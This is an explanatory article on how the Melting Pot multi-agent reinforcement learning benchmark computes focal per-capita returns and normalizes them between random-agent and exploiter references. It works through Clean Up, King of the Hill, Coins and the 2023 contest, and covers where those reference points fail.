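# How Melting Pot Scores Are Normalized and Averaged, and What They Measure

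## Scenarios, co-players and the raw score

Melting Pot is a suite of games for testing multi-agent reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment, each from its own rewards. Researchers train a group of agents on one game, then place some of them in the same game with players they did not encounter in training, and record how much reward the trained agents collect. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced the suite with 21 games and about 85 tests. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to over 50 games and over 250 tests.

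Melting Pot exists because agents that learn only with each other can become very good at playing together but play badly with anyone else. Other parts of machine learning guard against this kind of overfitting with held-out test data. In reinforcement learning, building a new test environment takes about as much work as making a new computer game. But in a multiplayer game, changing the co-players changes the task, and reinforcement learning can also train the new co-players. The central "equation" of the 2021 paper is therefore that a substrate (the game environment) plus a background population (the new co-players) equals a scenario.

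Leibo and colleagues explain what they want from a good population of agents by way of a company that makes self-driving cars. The company does not know in advance whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. Its fleet should therefore

1. perform well across a range of social situations in which individuals depend on one another,
2. deal effectively with unfamiliar individuals, who may well be human, and
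3. pass a universalization test, that is, give a good answer to the question "what if everyone behaved like that?"

The description that now accompanies the software, Google DeepMind's *Melting Pot*, lists the first two aims and omits universalization.

### The game and the two populations

A substrate is the game without its players: the map, the objects, the rules and the rewards. Formally, it is an N-player, partially observable, general-sum Markov game. At every step, each player sees part of the current state and picks an action. The players' combined actions and chance determine the next state and a separate reward for each player. "General-sum" means that the players' rewards may conflict, coincide or be a mix of the two. The agents are not told the rules and must learn them by playing.

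Clean Up, for example, is a substrate for seven players. Apples grow in an orchard, and a player earns 1 point for each apple it collects. A nearby river fills with pollution at a constant rate. Apples grow more slowly as the river gets dirtier, and they stop growing once pollution passes a certain threshold. Players can clean the river only from close by, so a player has to leave the orchard to clean and earns nothing while doing it. Players can also fire a beam that removes whoever it hits from the game for 50 steps. Each player does best in the short run by harvesting while someone else cleans, but if all seven do this, the apples soon run out.

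The trained agents under test form the focal population. Their developers may use the substrate however and as much as they like during training, but may not train on the test scenarios. For the 2021 baselines, Leibo and colleagues trained one agent per player slot (seven for Clean Up) for a billion steps each. Technically, a population is a probability distribution over policies. A policy is a rule that turns a player's history of observations and actions into probabilities for its next action. The 2021 focal populations gave equal probability to each trained agent. Since observations and actions can differ between substrates, each substrate needs a new population, and Melting Pot ultimately evaluates the training method that produced all of them.

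The background population consists of bots that the suite's designers trained in advance. They start from a behaviour they want to see and usually look for a reward that produces it. This is easier than the focal agents' task, because the designers can reward a bot directly for events inside the game, such as zapping another player. Some behaviours are hard to produce with a single reward. To make a Clean Up bot that cleans only while others clean, the designers trained a network to pursue several simple goals, then wrote a short Python script that switches between them when certain events occur. They test candidate bots in 10 to 30 episodes with other bots and reject those that don't behave as intended.

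### Resident mode, visitor mode and universalization

A scenario fixes the substrate, the bots and how the player slots are split between focal players and bots. In resident mode, focal players outnumber bots, and the scenario usually tests whether the focal players' way of getting along holds up when a few unfamiliar bots are present. In visitor mode, bots outnumber focal players, and the scenario usually tests whether the focal players can adopt the majority's habits without retraining. Some scenarios split the slots evenly, for instance when a focal team plays a team of bots.

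Agapiou and colleagues describe nine scenarios for Clean Up. Five are enough to show how much the right behaviour depends on the co-players.

| Scenario | Focal players | Bots | Mode | What the bots do | What pays for the focal players |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SC 0 | 3 | 4 | visitor | clean, rarely eat, never react to free riders | eat and leave the river alone |
| SC 1 | 4 | 3 | resident | eat, never clean | clean together, then get back to the orchard in time |
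| SC 2 | 3 | 4 | visitor | alternate 200 steps of cleaning with 200 of eating, cleaning first | clean while the bots eat |
| SC 4 | 6 | 1 | resident | cleans when at least two others clean | have two players spend some of their time cleaning |
| SC 5 | 5 | 2 | resident | clean when at least three others clean | have three players spend some of their time cleaning |

A focal agent is not told which scenario it is in and has to infer this from what the others do. A fixed habit that is ideal in one scenario can be disastrous in another. Harvesting without pause is the right behavior for the three focal agents in SC 0, but if the four in SC 1 do the same, no one is left to clean.

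In the universalization test, the evaluator draws a single policy from the focal population and puts a copy of it in every slot, so seven copies of the same agent play Clean Up. If that agent only eats, the river fills up and the apples stop growing, and if it only cleans, nobody picks the apples. Because the test needs no background population, a developer could easily build it into training, and it would then no longer measure generalization. Leibo and colleagues concede this and keep the test for diagnosis. None of the nine Clean Up scenarios in *Melting Pot 2.0* is a universalization test.

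In the 2021 baselines, whose algorithms are now dated, one population's scores varied widely between tests. Leibo and colleagues trained it on Clean Up with a prosocial variant of the V-MPO algorithm, which rewards each agent with the group's average return rather than its own. The agents collected 188.6 apples each when playing among themselves, 354.5 when three of them joined the cleaning bots of SC 0, and 28.4 with the three free riders of SC 1. In the universalization test they collected 13.5. The fall from 188.6 to 13.5 suggests that some agents had specialized in cleaning and others in eating, which works when the whole training group is present but fails with seven copies of one member. Leibo and colleagues draw that conclusion about another substrate, a chemistry game in which a population's return fell from 237.9 to 1.5.

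### The focal per-capita return

All the numbers in the last paragraph are raw scores of the same type, and the formula behind them is short. Number the player slots from 1 to $N$. The scenario configuration is a vector $\mathbf{c} = (c_1, \ldots, c_N)$ of ones and zeros, where $c_i = 1$ if slot $i$ belongs to a focal player and $c_i = 0$ if it belongs to a bot. Write $m$ for the number of ones, $f$ for the focal population and $g$ for the background population. The policy in slot $i$ then comes from the distribution

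$$h_i(\pi) = f(\pi)^{c_i}\, g(\pi)^{1-c_i}.$$

The exponents are a switch. With $c_i = 1$ the second factor becomes 1 and the slot draws from $f$; with $c_i = 0$ the first factor becomes 1 and the slot draws from $g$. The focal per-capita return on a substrate $\mathcal{M}$ is

$$\bar{R}(f \mid \mathcal{M}, \mathbf{c}, g) = \frac{1}{m} \; \mathbb{E}_{\boldsymbol{\pi} \sim h_1 \times \cdots \times h_N} \left[ \, \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i \, R_i(\boldsymbol{\pi} \mid \mathcal{M}) \right].$$

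Here $R_i(\boldsymbol{\pi} \mid \mathcal{M})$ is player $i$'s expected total reward over an episode, given the policies $\boldsymbol{\pi} = (\pi_1, \ldots, \pi_N)$ that occupy the slots. The factor $c_i$ removes the bots' rewards from the sum. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the policies, each drawn independently from its $h_i$, and dividing by $m$ gives the mean per focal player. Evaluators estimate this score by running many episodes. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a public competition held in 2023 on four of the substrates, in which the organizers ran 80 episodes per scenario for the final ranking.

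The sum leaves out the bots' rewards, but their behaviour still affects it because every $R_i$ depends on what all $N$ players do. Leibo and colleagues treat the bots as part of the environment, which makes the scenario a new game for the $m$ focal players.

The draws are independent, so the same agent can fill several slots in one episode. Suppose that training on Clean Up has produced two dedicated cleaners and five dedicated eaters. In training all seven are always present, and the orchard does well. In SC 1 the evaluator draws four focal players from the seven, and the chance of drawing no cleaner is $(5/7)^4$, or about 26%. In those episodes the river stays dirty. Leibo and colleagues impose this penalty deliberately, because they want generalists, or at least a division of labour that forms during the episode. A developer can also avoid the random draw. According to the *Appendix for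 the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report*, a team could submit a population of one policy, in which case every focal slot holds the same agent.

The later papers keep the same quantity but change the notation slightly. Agapiou and colleagues extend it to games in which players have different roles, such as the parent and the child in the Daycare substrate, so the agent in each slot is sampled from those trained for its role. Trivedi and colleagues sum to $m$ instead of $N$, which gives the same result if the focal players occupy the first $m$ slots.

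Now an invented episode of Clean Up with three focal players and four bots. Let the configuration be $\mathbf{c} = (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0)$, and let the seven players finish with 150, 10, 6, 120, 4, 30 and 0 apples. The vector picks out slots 1, 4 and 6:

$$\frac{150 + 120 + 30}{3} = 100.$$

That is the episode's contribution to the raw score, which excludes the bots' 20 apples. Averaging over all seven players would have given 320/7, or about 45.7.

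### Why the designers did not use the total

Agapiou and colleagues reject the collective return, the sum of all players' rewards including the bots', as the primary metric because it doesn't suit every game in the suite. Melting Pot includes purely competitive games, games of pure common interest and many mixed-motive games in between, and in a zero-sum game the total is zero however anyone plays. For a social dilemma like Clean Up, the collective return looks like the better measure, since it rises when the group as a whole does well.

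In King of the Hill, two teams of four fight over the centre of a map, and one team's gains equal the other's losses. In one 2021 scenario, where the focal team plays a team of bots, agents trained with V-MPO averaged 627.8 and agents trained with A3C, an older algorithm, averaged −895.0. The collective return is zero for both, so researchers can distinguish the two populations only with a measure that leaves out one side. The designers also wanted a single, easily interpreted metric for comparing algorithms across every scenario, and the focal per-capita return is meaningful in all of them.

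The argument is sound, but it shows only that the total cannot be the single score for the entire suite. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) counts 37 of 50 Melting Pot environments as non-zero-sum, and in those the total does vary with behaviour. The 2023 contest used only mixed-motive games, so the zero-sum objection did not apply. Trivedi and colleagues define social welfare as the sum of all players' returns and include it in their notion of cooperative intelligence, yet the contest ranked entries by focal return. As a safeguard, they admitted only scenarios in which an agent can reach its own goals while promoting social welfare, but a high-scoring agent in such a scenario may still not have cooperated.

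Readers comparing results across papers should check which average each paper reports. *Transformer World Model for Sample Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, plots the average reward across all agents on Melting Pot games during training, which is a different quantity from the focal per-capita return on a test scenario.

### What the formula leaves out

Two more invented episodes, set beside the one above, show what the raw score cannot see.

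| Episode | Focal players' apples | Bots' apples | Focal per-capita return | Total of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 150, 120, 30 | 10, 6, 4, 0 | 100 | 320 |
| B | 100, 100, 100 | 40, 40, 40, 40 | 100 | 460 |
| C | 110, 110, 110 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 110 | 330 |

The score formula leaves out the background players' returns. Episodes A and B get the same score, although the background players earned eight times as much in B, and episode C gets the highest score of the three, although they earned nothing. A focal population gains nothing by leaving apples for the background players and loses nothing by stripping the orchard in front of them, unless they respond in a way that leaves the focal players with fewer apples. Reciprocating background players do respond this way, so the score reflects some of the harm done to them, but it reflects none of the harm done to the altruists in SC 0.

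The formula also ignores how the focal players divide the reward. In A one focal player collected five times as much as another, while in B all three collected the same. Agapiou and colleagues acknowledge this in their notes on Commons Harvest: Closed, a substrate where apples grow in rooms that a single player can defend. Agents learn to seize a room and keep everyone else out. Taking turns could in principle yield just as many apples with far less inequality, but it would not raise the score, because the mean is the same however the apples are divided. The 2021 and 2022 papers both propose measuring the bots' returns, and the inequality among them, as secondary metrics, but neither metric would detect inequality among the focal players.

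## How a raw return becomes a score between 0 and 1

A focal per-capita return is measured in the reward units of its own game, and the scale of those units varies widely. In King of the Hill, each member of a team earns 1 point on every frame in which the team controls the hill, at the other team's expense. Leibo and colleagues (2021) reported returns from −991.1 to 627.8 for this game. In the two-player version of Running with Scissors, a spatial form of rock-paper-scissors, players earn or lose points only when one of them challenges the other, and the best return they reported was 0.39. The difference in scale also complicates training, so Agapiou and colleagues gave all their algorithms a PopArt layer, which rescales learning signals, to let one set of training settings serve every game.

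### What goes wrong with raw averages

Mehta, Mahajan and Kumar (2023) presented *marl-jax*, a software package for training groups of agents and testing them with unfamiliar co-players. They reported raw returns without rescaling them. One of their games was Daycare, the substrate with parent and child roles, on which they tested IMPALA, a general-purpose algorithm, and OPRE, which is designed to cope with new partners.

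| Algorithm | SC 0 | SC 1 | SC 2 | SC 3 | Raw average (added here) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | 0.89 | 109.11 | 0.22 | 154.56 | 66.2 |
| OPRE | 0.33 | 126.00 | 0.00 | 171.33 | 74.4 |

OPRE has the higher average, and scenarios 0 and 2 barely affect that result. IMPALA did better in both, but by a combined 0.78 points, while OPRE led in the other two by a combined 33.66. OPRE would still have the higher average if IMPALA's return in scenario 0 were ten times as large. On Externality Mushrooms, another substrate, Mehta and colleagues report IMPALA returns of 547.70, 13.21, 293.02 and 38.04, so a single scenario accounts for 61% of the total.

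A second problem, which would exist even without averaging, is that a raw return means little without something to compare it with. A reader who sees that IMPALA earned 0.89 in scenario 0 can't tell whether it failed. IMPALA played almost perfectly if no agent could earn more than 1 there, but it learned nothing useful if a competent agent would earn 100.

### The exploiter and the random agent

Melting Pot's designers chose two reference agents to set the scale. For the top, they trained an exploiter in the focal slots of one test scenario, with its bots in place, using an ordinary learning algorithm. It trained for up to a billion steps, the same limit that applied to the agents under test on the bare substrate, and was rewarded only with its own return. The algorithm was A3C in 2021. In 2022 it was ACB, a renamed version of the 2021 A3C with PopArt added, or in some cases OPRE.

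Each exploiter trains on one scenario, so a suite with over 250 scenarios needs over 250 exploiters. An exploiter practices with the test's own bots, which the rules forbid for the focal population, and it can specialize completely because it only ever meets one set of bots. It should therefore usually do at least as well as an agent without that practice, and this is the only reason to treat its return as a rough upper bound. The bound fails in a number of scenarios, partly because a purely selfish learner does badly where the game demands cooperation.

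The random agent's return sets the bottom of the scale. This agent ignores what it observes and picks each action with equal probability. Its return is what a player with no skill gets in a scenario, which is often not zero. In SC 5 of the 2021 version of Clean Up, random agents collected 42.0 apples each. An agent with a return of 50 there has learned very little, although 50 would be an excellent return in some other scenario.

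### The formula

Write $R$ for a population's focal per-capita return in a scenario, $L$ for the return that marks the bottom of the scale and $H$ for the return that marks the top. The normalized score is

$$s = \frac{R - L}{H - L}.$$

The score uses min-max normalization: the population's return minus the low reference, divided by the high reference minus the low reference. A population that matches the low reference scores 0, and one that matches the high reference scores 1.

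Allelopathic Harvest makes a convenient example. Sixteen players plant and eat berries of three colours, and berries of one colour ripen faster the more that colour dominates the map. Each player prefers one colour. In SC 0, as Agapiou and colleagues describe it, four focal players who like red berries join twelve bots who plant green ones. The 2021 returns were 66.8 for the exploiter, 60.7 for V-MPO, 42.6 for A3C and −18.9 for the random agent. (The algorithms are out of date, but the arithmetic isn't.) The negative figure probably comes from a rule that takes 10 points from a player whom others zap twice in quick succession. With $L = -18.9$ and $H = 66.8$,

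$$s_{\text{V-MPO}} = \frac{60.7 + 18.9}{66.8 + 18.9} = \frac{79.6}{85.7} \approx 0.93, \qquad s_{\text{A3C}} = \frac{42.6 + 18.9}{85.7} = \frac{61.5}{85.7} \approx 0.72.$$

Dividing each return by the exploiter's would give 0.91 and 0.64. The formula also gives both populations some credit for avoiding the random agent's losses.

Multiplying every reward in the game by ten doesn't change the score, and neither does adding a constant to every player's return. This makes scenarios comparable, but a point of return changes the score by very different amounts in different scenarios. In Running with Scissors SC 2, the 2021 references are −0.01 and 0.39, so an extra 0.04 points raises the score by 0.1. In Territory: Rooms SC 1, where players claim walls and defend them, the references are 1.8 and 273.4, so raising the score by 0.1 takes about 27 points. In effect, the designers decided that the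 gap between random play and a trained exploiter counts the same in every scenario. Where that gap is small, small errors in the measured returns become large errors in the score.

### When the pool of agents sets the scale

In the 2021 and 2022 papers, the worst agent in each scenario gets 0 and the best gets 1, whichever agents those are. The usual summary of the method, used so far here, instead sets $L$ to the random agent's return and $H$ to the exploiter's. In 2021 the agents were A3C, V-MPO and OPRE, a prosocial variant of each (except on zero-sum games), the exploiter and the random agent. The two rules give the same scores in Allelopathic Harvest SC 0, because the exploiter had the highest return and the random agent the lowest.

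The two versions differ in Clean Up SC 5, where prosocial V-MPO beat the exploiter. The table below shows both versions, calculated from the 2021 returns. The last column adds a hypothetical newcomer that collects 400 apples.

| Agent | Raw return | Random = 0, exploiter = 1 | Worst = 0, best = 1 | Worst = 0, best = 1, with the newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial V-MPO | 271.7 | 1.07 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
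| Exploiter | 256.1 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Prosocial A3C | 194.4 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| OPRE | 134.4 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Random agent | 42.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Prosocial V-MPO's score falls by more than a third even though its play hasn't changed, because another agent was added to the comparison. A new agent changes the existing scores only if its return falls outside the previous range of returns, and then it changes every score except the one at the opposite end.

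Under this rule, a score depends on which competitors are included. The 2021 and 2022 papers use different sets of algorithms and exploiters, so a 0.7 in one is not equivalent to a 0.7 in the other. The problem is worse for the universalization tests, which had no trained exploiter. On Clean Up, the best universalization return in 2021 was prosocial A3C's 20.9 apples per player. That return gets a score of 1, even though prosocial V-MPO got 188.6 when its agents played in their usual group.

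Leibo and colleagues also min-max rescale the background players' returns and the Elo ratings they use to rank algorithms. A zero in their Elo chart means the algorithm ranked last among those compared.

### The contest's fixed range

A leaderboard could hardly use the pool rule, since each strong new entry would have changed the scores of all the earlier ones. The 2023 contest froze the pool instead. AIcrowd, the platform that hosted the contest, published the rule: in each scenario, the worst of the Melting Pot 2.0 baselines marks 0 and the best marks 1. Entries do not move these marks, so an entry can land outside them. Had the 2021 figures for Clean Up SC 5 supplied the range, a team whose agents collected 400 apples each would have scored

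$$\frac{400 - 42.0}{271.7 - 42.0} \approx 1.56,$$

and a team whose agents collected 20 would have scored about −0.10.

Trivedi and colleagues describe this step in two ways in their account of the contest. In one place, they say the best and worst Melting Pot 2.0 baselines set the range. In another, they say they used a random policy and the exploiters to find the best and worst methods. The difference comes from a rule change during the contest. The leaderboard had been using the exploiter's return as the upper bound and the random agent's as the lower. In AIcrowd's *Evaluation Score Update*, the organizers announced that they were switching to the highest and lowest baselines, as in Melting Pot 2.0, and would keep the new rule for the final evaluation. The two descriptions also overlap, because the exploiter and the random agent are among the baselines and are the highest and lowest of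 them in most scenarios.

The organizers told participants that the switch would act only as a scale factor, the same for all teams, and that they expected no significant change in the ranking. This is right about a single scenario and too quick about the average. Let $L$ and $H$ be the old references in a scenario and $L'$ and $H'$ the new ones. Substituting one formula into the other gives

$$s' = \alpha s + \beta, \qquad \alpha = \frac{H - L}{H' - L'}, \qquad \beta = \frac{L - L'}{H' - L'}.$$

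Both constants are the same for every team in a scenario, so the order of teams within it cannot change. The shift $\beta$ also cancels when two teams are compared. But $\alpha$ varies by scenario. It is 1 where the old and new references coincide and less than 1 where some other baseline beat the exploiter or did worse than the random agent, so changing the references changes how much each scenario counts in the average.

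Suppose team X scores 0.9 and 0.4 in two scenarios and team Y scores 0.6 and 0.8. Y leads on average, 0.70 to 0.65. Now suppose new references double the range in the second scenario and leave the first unchanged. X's scores become 0.9 and 0.2, Y's become 0.6 and 0.4, and X leads, 0.55 to 0.50. Gaps of nearly that size did occur on Clean Up, one of the contest's substrates. In SC 4 in 2021, prosocial V-MPO collected 250.5 apples and the exploiter collected 160.3. In SC 1, a public scenario in the contest, Agapiou and colleagues found the exploiter no better than the random agent, so the old range there had no usable width. A reversal still requires the teams' averages to be fairly close, and the organizers may well have been right that no important reversal would follow.

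The source of the range in the final round is less clear. The contest ranked its 23 finalists on 51 held-out scenarios that the organizers had made for it, so the 2022 baseline results could not have covered them. Presumably the organizers ran the old baselines on the new scenarios. Trivedi and colleagues write that many teams improved on the published benchmarks as measured on the same scenarios, which suggests that the organizers did so. If the pool included exploiters, each new scenario would have needed its own training run.

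Eight of the 23 teams finished with an average above 1, which Trivedi and colleagues take to mean that they outperformed the best baseline. In one way that understates the result, because the best baseline changes from scenario to scenario. In the six Clean Up scenarios of 2021, the exploiter came first three times and prosocial V-MPO the other three, so neither would have averaged 1. An average of 1 matches a composite player that uses the best baseline in each scenario, which may be better than any single baseline. But the score has no upper limit, so a team that scores 2.5 in one scenario and 0.5 in three others also averages 1, despite doing worse than the best baseline in three of the four. Passing the best baseline also doesn't imply that a team cooperated, since the normalized score only rescales the focal return.

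### Rescaling a second time

Some of the later analysis put the contest data through another min-max step. To infer separate abilities from the scores, Trivedi and colleagues took 51 scenario scores for each of eight submissions, 408 in all. They rescaled these already normalized scores to lie between 0 and 1, partly to make their models' output easier to interpret. On the new scale, 0 is the lowest score in the data set and 1 is the highest, so the baselines no longer define the endpoints.

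For example, if the contest scores in the data ran from −0.5 to 2.5, a team that matched the best baseline would move from 1 to 0.5, and a team that matched the worst would move from 0 to about 0.17. A prediction error of 0.1 on the new scale would be an error of 0.3 on the contest's scale. Unlike a change of references, this second step changes what the numbers mean without changing the weight of one scenario against another, because it uses the same pair of extremes for the whole data set.

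### Reporting in 2025

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the contest's submissions in *Beyond the high score* and kept the range from the Melting Pot 2.0 baselines. A score above 1 means the focal agents did better than the best baseline, and a score below 0 means they did worse than the worst. Eight of the lower-performing submissions ran for only 20 episodes instead of the usual 80, so the random error in their mean returns is about twice as large. Dividing by $H - L$ carries that error into the score.

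Other work of the same year does not use the scale. The 2025 paper on a transformer world model reports training curves, and the designers' references do not apply to these because an exploiter exists only for a particular test scenario. Such curves can show that one method learns faster than another on the same game, but readers cannot compare them with contest scores or with the scenario returns of Mehta and colleagues, which are also raw but come from tests with bots.

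Anyone who knows $L$ and $H$ can turn a normalized score back into a return, since $R = L + s(H - L)$, and then apply whichever rule they prefer. Readers cannot do this if a paper publishes only $s$ or only $R$. The references can be easy to obtain for the existing scenarios, because Google DeepMind distributes an evaluation notebook with the software in which researchers can view the 2022 baseline results.

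## Where the random and exploiter references fail

In 2021 the exploiter often failed as an upper bound. Leibo and colleagues give an exploiter's return for 81 scenarios, and in 29 of them at least one population that had never met the bots did better than the exploiter trained against them, though sometimes by a margin small enough to be chance. Agapiou and colleagues list the worst cases in the 2022 suite, where the exploiter did no better than the random agent.

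| Substrate | Scenarios | Bots in those scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | SC 1 | three players who eat and never clean |
| Collaborative Cooking: Asymmetric, Circuit, Cramped, Figure Eight | SC 2 in each | a cook who never moves |
| Commons Harvest: Closed | SC 3 | players who zap others and try to take over the apple rooms |
| King of the Hill | SC 0, 1, 3 | a trained opposing team (and, in SC 3, three trained teammates) |
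| Predator Prey: Random Forest | SC 3 | five predators and seven prey, joined by one focal prey |
| Running with Scissors: Repeated | SC 0 to 4 | opponents whose choices vary between episodes or within one |
| Territory: Inside Out | SC 1 | four aggressive neighbours |

The list contains 16 of more than 250 scenarios, but they are clustered in certain substrates. King of the Hill has four scenarios in the 2022 suite and three are on the list, so most of the scores in that substrate's average depend on a failed reference.

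### Bots that an exploiter cannot learn from

In the 2021 version of King of the Hill SC 0, the exploiter and the random agent both returned −990.4, meaning the bots held the hill for about 990 more frames than either did. V-MPO, which had trained only with its own population, returned −3.2, nearly a draw.

Leibo and colleagues attribute this to how the two kinds of agent train. An exploiter that faces a skilled team from its first episode loses by about 990 whatever it tries, so it gets almost no information about what works. In self-play, all eight players start equally unskilled. A player who stumbles onto the hill and paints some of it may already get some reward, and the opponents become harder to beat only as the whole group improves. Self-play alone isn't enough, since A3C also trained that way and returned −969.5.

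References like these break the formula. In SC 0 the top and bottom of the scale are the same number, so the score would require dividing by zero. In SC 1 the exploiter's −991.1 was slightly below the random agent's −990.6, and V-MPO won with 627.8:

$$\frac{627.8 + 990.6}{-991.1 + 990.6} = \frac{1618.4}{-0.5} \approx -3237.$$

The best population would get by far the lowest score. Both papers set 0 at the worst agent and 1 at the best, which avoids this but also gives V-MPO a 1 for a near-draw in SC 0. King of the Hill is zero-sum, so a team that beat the bots as badly as the bots beat the random agent would earn 990.4. If 990.4 were the top of the scale, V-MPO would score 0.50. Agapiou and colleagues acknowledge that scores look artificially high where the exploiter failed.

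In the kitchens on the list, the exploiter struggles with the task rather than with a strong opponent. Alongside a cook who never moves, it has to carry out the whole recipe by itself, and it earns nothing until it delivers a dish. Earlier researchers of this game usually gave their agents extra training rewards for intermediate steps. Agapiou and colleagues left those rewards off to use the same method on every substrate, and they say that finding the solution without them is very hard. Turning the rewards on for the exploiters alone would be an easy fix. The focal populations would still train under the standard rules, and the exploiters would only need to show what return is possible.

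In Running with Scissors: Repeated, the ordinary exploiter failed in the five scenarios where the opponent's choice varies. It is not listed as failing in the other four, where the opponent always plays rock, always plays paper, always plays scissors, or is easy to fool. The exploiter can memorize one answer to a fixed opponent, but it has to watch what a varying opponent collects and respond.

The errors that come from a narrow gap between the references can be very large. In SC 1 of the 2021 two-player version, the random agent returned −0.02, the exploiter 0.00 and OPRE 0.06. With the random agent at 0 and the exploiter at 1, OPRE scores $0.08/0.02 = 4$. But the published returns have only two decimals, and rounding alone leaves room for any score between about 2.7 and 8. In general, a small error $\varepsilon$ in the top reference changes a score $s$ by about

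$$-\frac{s\,\varepsilon}{H-L},$$

and the same error in the bottom reference changes it by about $-(1-s)\,\varepsilon/(H-L)$. Running more episodes with the population under test does nothing about either error, because both come from the references.

### Selfish exploiters in games that reward restraint

Commons Harvest: Open is an orchard in which apples grow back only near other apples. An eaten apple returns with a probability of 0.025 per step if at least three apples remain nearby, 0.005 if two remain, 0.001 if one remains and 0 if none do, so a patch that loses all its apples never recovers. Each player still has a reason to take the last apple before someone else does, and an exploiter rewarded only for its own apples learns to do this. The table gives the 2021 returns for SC 0 and scores calculated from them.

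| Agent | Raw return | Random = 0, exploiter = 1 | Worst = 0, best = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial V-MPO | 24.5 | 2.40 | 1.00 |
| Prosocial OPRE | 23.7 | 2.27 | 0.94 |
| Exploiter | 16.1 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| A3C | 16.1 | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Random agent | 10.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A3C matched the exploiter without having trained against the bots. It would therefore get a perfect score on the random-to-exploiter scale, even though both harvest badly.

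The random agent is a poor lower bound in this game too. In the universalization test it collected 30.3 apples per player, while the selfish versions of A3C, OPRE and V-MPO collected between 16.1 and 16.3. Random players probably find apples too slowly to strip the patches. On the worst-to-best scale, A3C scores 0 in this test and the random agent scores 0.29.

In Clean Up, whether a selfish exploiter is a good reference depends on the bots. In the 2021 scenario SC 0, where altruists do the cleaning, the exploiter collected 722.6 apples and the next best agent collected 380.3, so the exploiter is a useful upper bound. In SC 1, with three free riders, the exploiter collected 0.0 because nobody had a selfish reason to clean. Prosocial V-MPO's 28.4 apples are therefore normalized to 1, although a group that cleaned and harvested well might collect far more.

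### A random agent that stays out of the way

In Collaborative Cooking, a focal player can earn a lot while contributing nothing, because it also gets the reward when the bots finish a dish. In the 2021 kitchen called Passable, every population scored 0.0 when it trained with its own members, so none of them had learned to cook. With the competent bots of SC 0, the same populations got the following returns.

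| Agent | Raw return | Random = 0, exploiter = 1 | Worst = 0, best = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiter | 268.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| A3C | 252.2 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| Random agent | 247.8 | 0.00 | 0.81 |
| OPRE | 230.6 | −0.85 | 0.65 |
| V-MPO | 161.5 | −4.27 | 0.00 |

The bots earned most of these points. The agents differ mainly in how much they got in the bots' way, and V-MPO's kitchen scored 86 points less than one with a player pressing buttons at random. A3C's 0.85 on the worst-to-best scale is only 0.04 above random play, so it isn't evidence of skilled cooking.

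By 2022 the random agent had the highest return of all in scenario 0. Agapiou and colleagues explain that it stayed out of the way of the competent bots while the trained agents interfered with them. With invented figures, suppose the random agent returns 250, the exploiter 240, a careful trained agent 235 and a clumsy one 200. The random-to-exploiter formula gives the careful agent

$$\frac{235 - 250}{240 - 250} = 1.5$$

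and the clumsy one 5.0, so the agent that does more damage gets the higher score. The worst-to-best scale puts them in the right order, at 0.7 and 0, but gives a perfect score to the random agent. Nothing on that scale distinguishes a good cook from a bystander.

Agapiou and colleagues found a milder version of this in Territory: Rooms SC 3 and Territory: Inside Out SC 5. The random agent beat some of the trained agents there but lost to most, so a trained agent's score sets the zero point for normalization.

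### Coins and the very low floor

Coins is a game for two players, each with a colour. Any coin is worth 1 point to the player who picks it up, but if it has the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. If a focal player picks up $a$ coins and its partner takes $b$ coins of the focal player's colour, the focal player's return is

$$R = a - 2b.$$

Two cooperators take only coins of their own colour, so neither loses points and both do well. If the partner ignores colour and collects $n$ coins, about $n/2$ of them are the focal player's colour, and the focal player loses about $n$ points. If the focal player also ignores colour and collects about as many coins, its return is near 0. A random agent collects few coins and still loses points for the ones its partner takes, so its return is close to $-n$.

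Agapiou and colleagues report that in Coins, mutual cooperation earns a large positive return, mutual defection earns around zero, and the random agent earns a large negative return. None of the algorithms they tested learned to cooperate, but all of them appeared to do well because the random agent did so badly. The researchers noticed the problem by watching the agents play.

In an invented example, the partner collects 60 coins, while the random agent collects 5 and gets a return of −55. Population X gets a return of 0, population Y gets 5, and two cooperators would get 45 each.

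| Scale | Score of X | Score of Y |
|---|---|---|
| Random agent = 0, best agent tested (Y) = 1 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Random agent = 0, mutual cooperation = 1 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Mutual defection = 0, mutual cooperation = 1 | 0.00 | 0.11 |

For any fixed $R$ and $H$, the score $(R-L)/(H-L)$ approaches 1 as the floor $L$ falls. A better exploiter would help only partly, because a population that never cooperates still scores 0.55 when mutual cooperation is the top of the scale. Only a different floor brings that score down to 0.

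Agapiou and colleagues say the problem affects all Coins scenarios, but the partner in SC 5 is a cooperator that takes only coins of its own colour. Under the rules, a random agent can't finish below 0 there unless the partner makes mistakes. An agent that ignores colour also deserves a good score in SC 0, 5 and 6, where that is the best reply. The scores are most misleading in SC 1 to 4, where the partner punishes defection and a cooperator would do much better.

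### What could replace the exploiter

Leibo and colleagues suggest training exploiters that share reward within the focal group. This suits the metric, because the score is the mean return of all focal players, while a selfish exploiter maximizes only its own return. These goals differ when there are several focal players, and they conflict in Commons Harvest: Open. With shared-reward exploiters as the reference, a score of 1 would mean that a population did as well as a team trained against these bots to maximize its joint return. The team could still exploit the bots, since it shares no reward with them.

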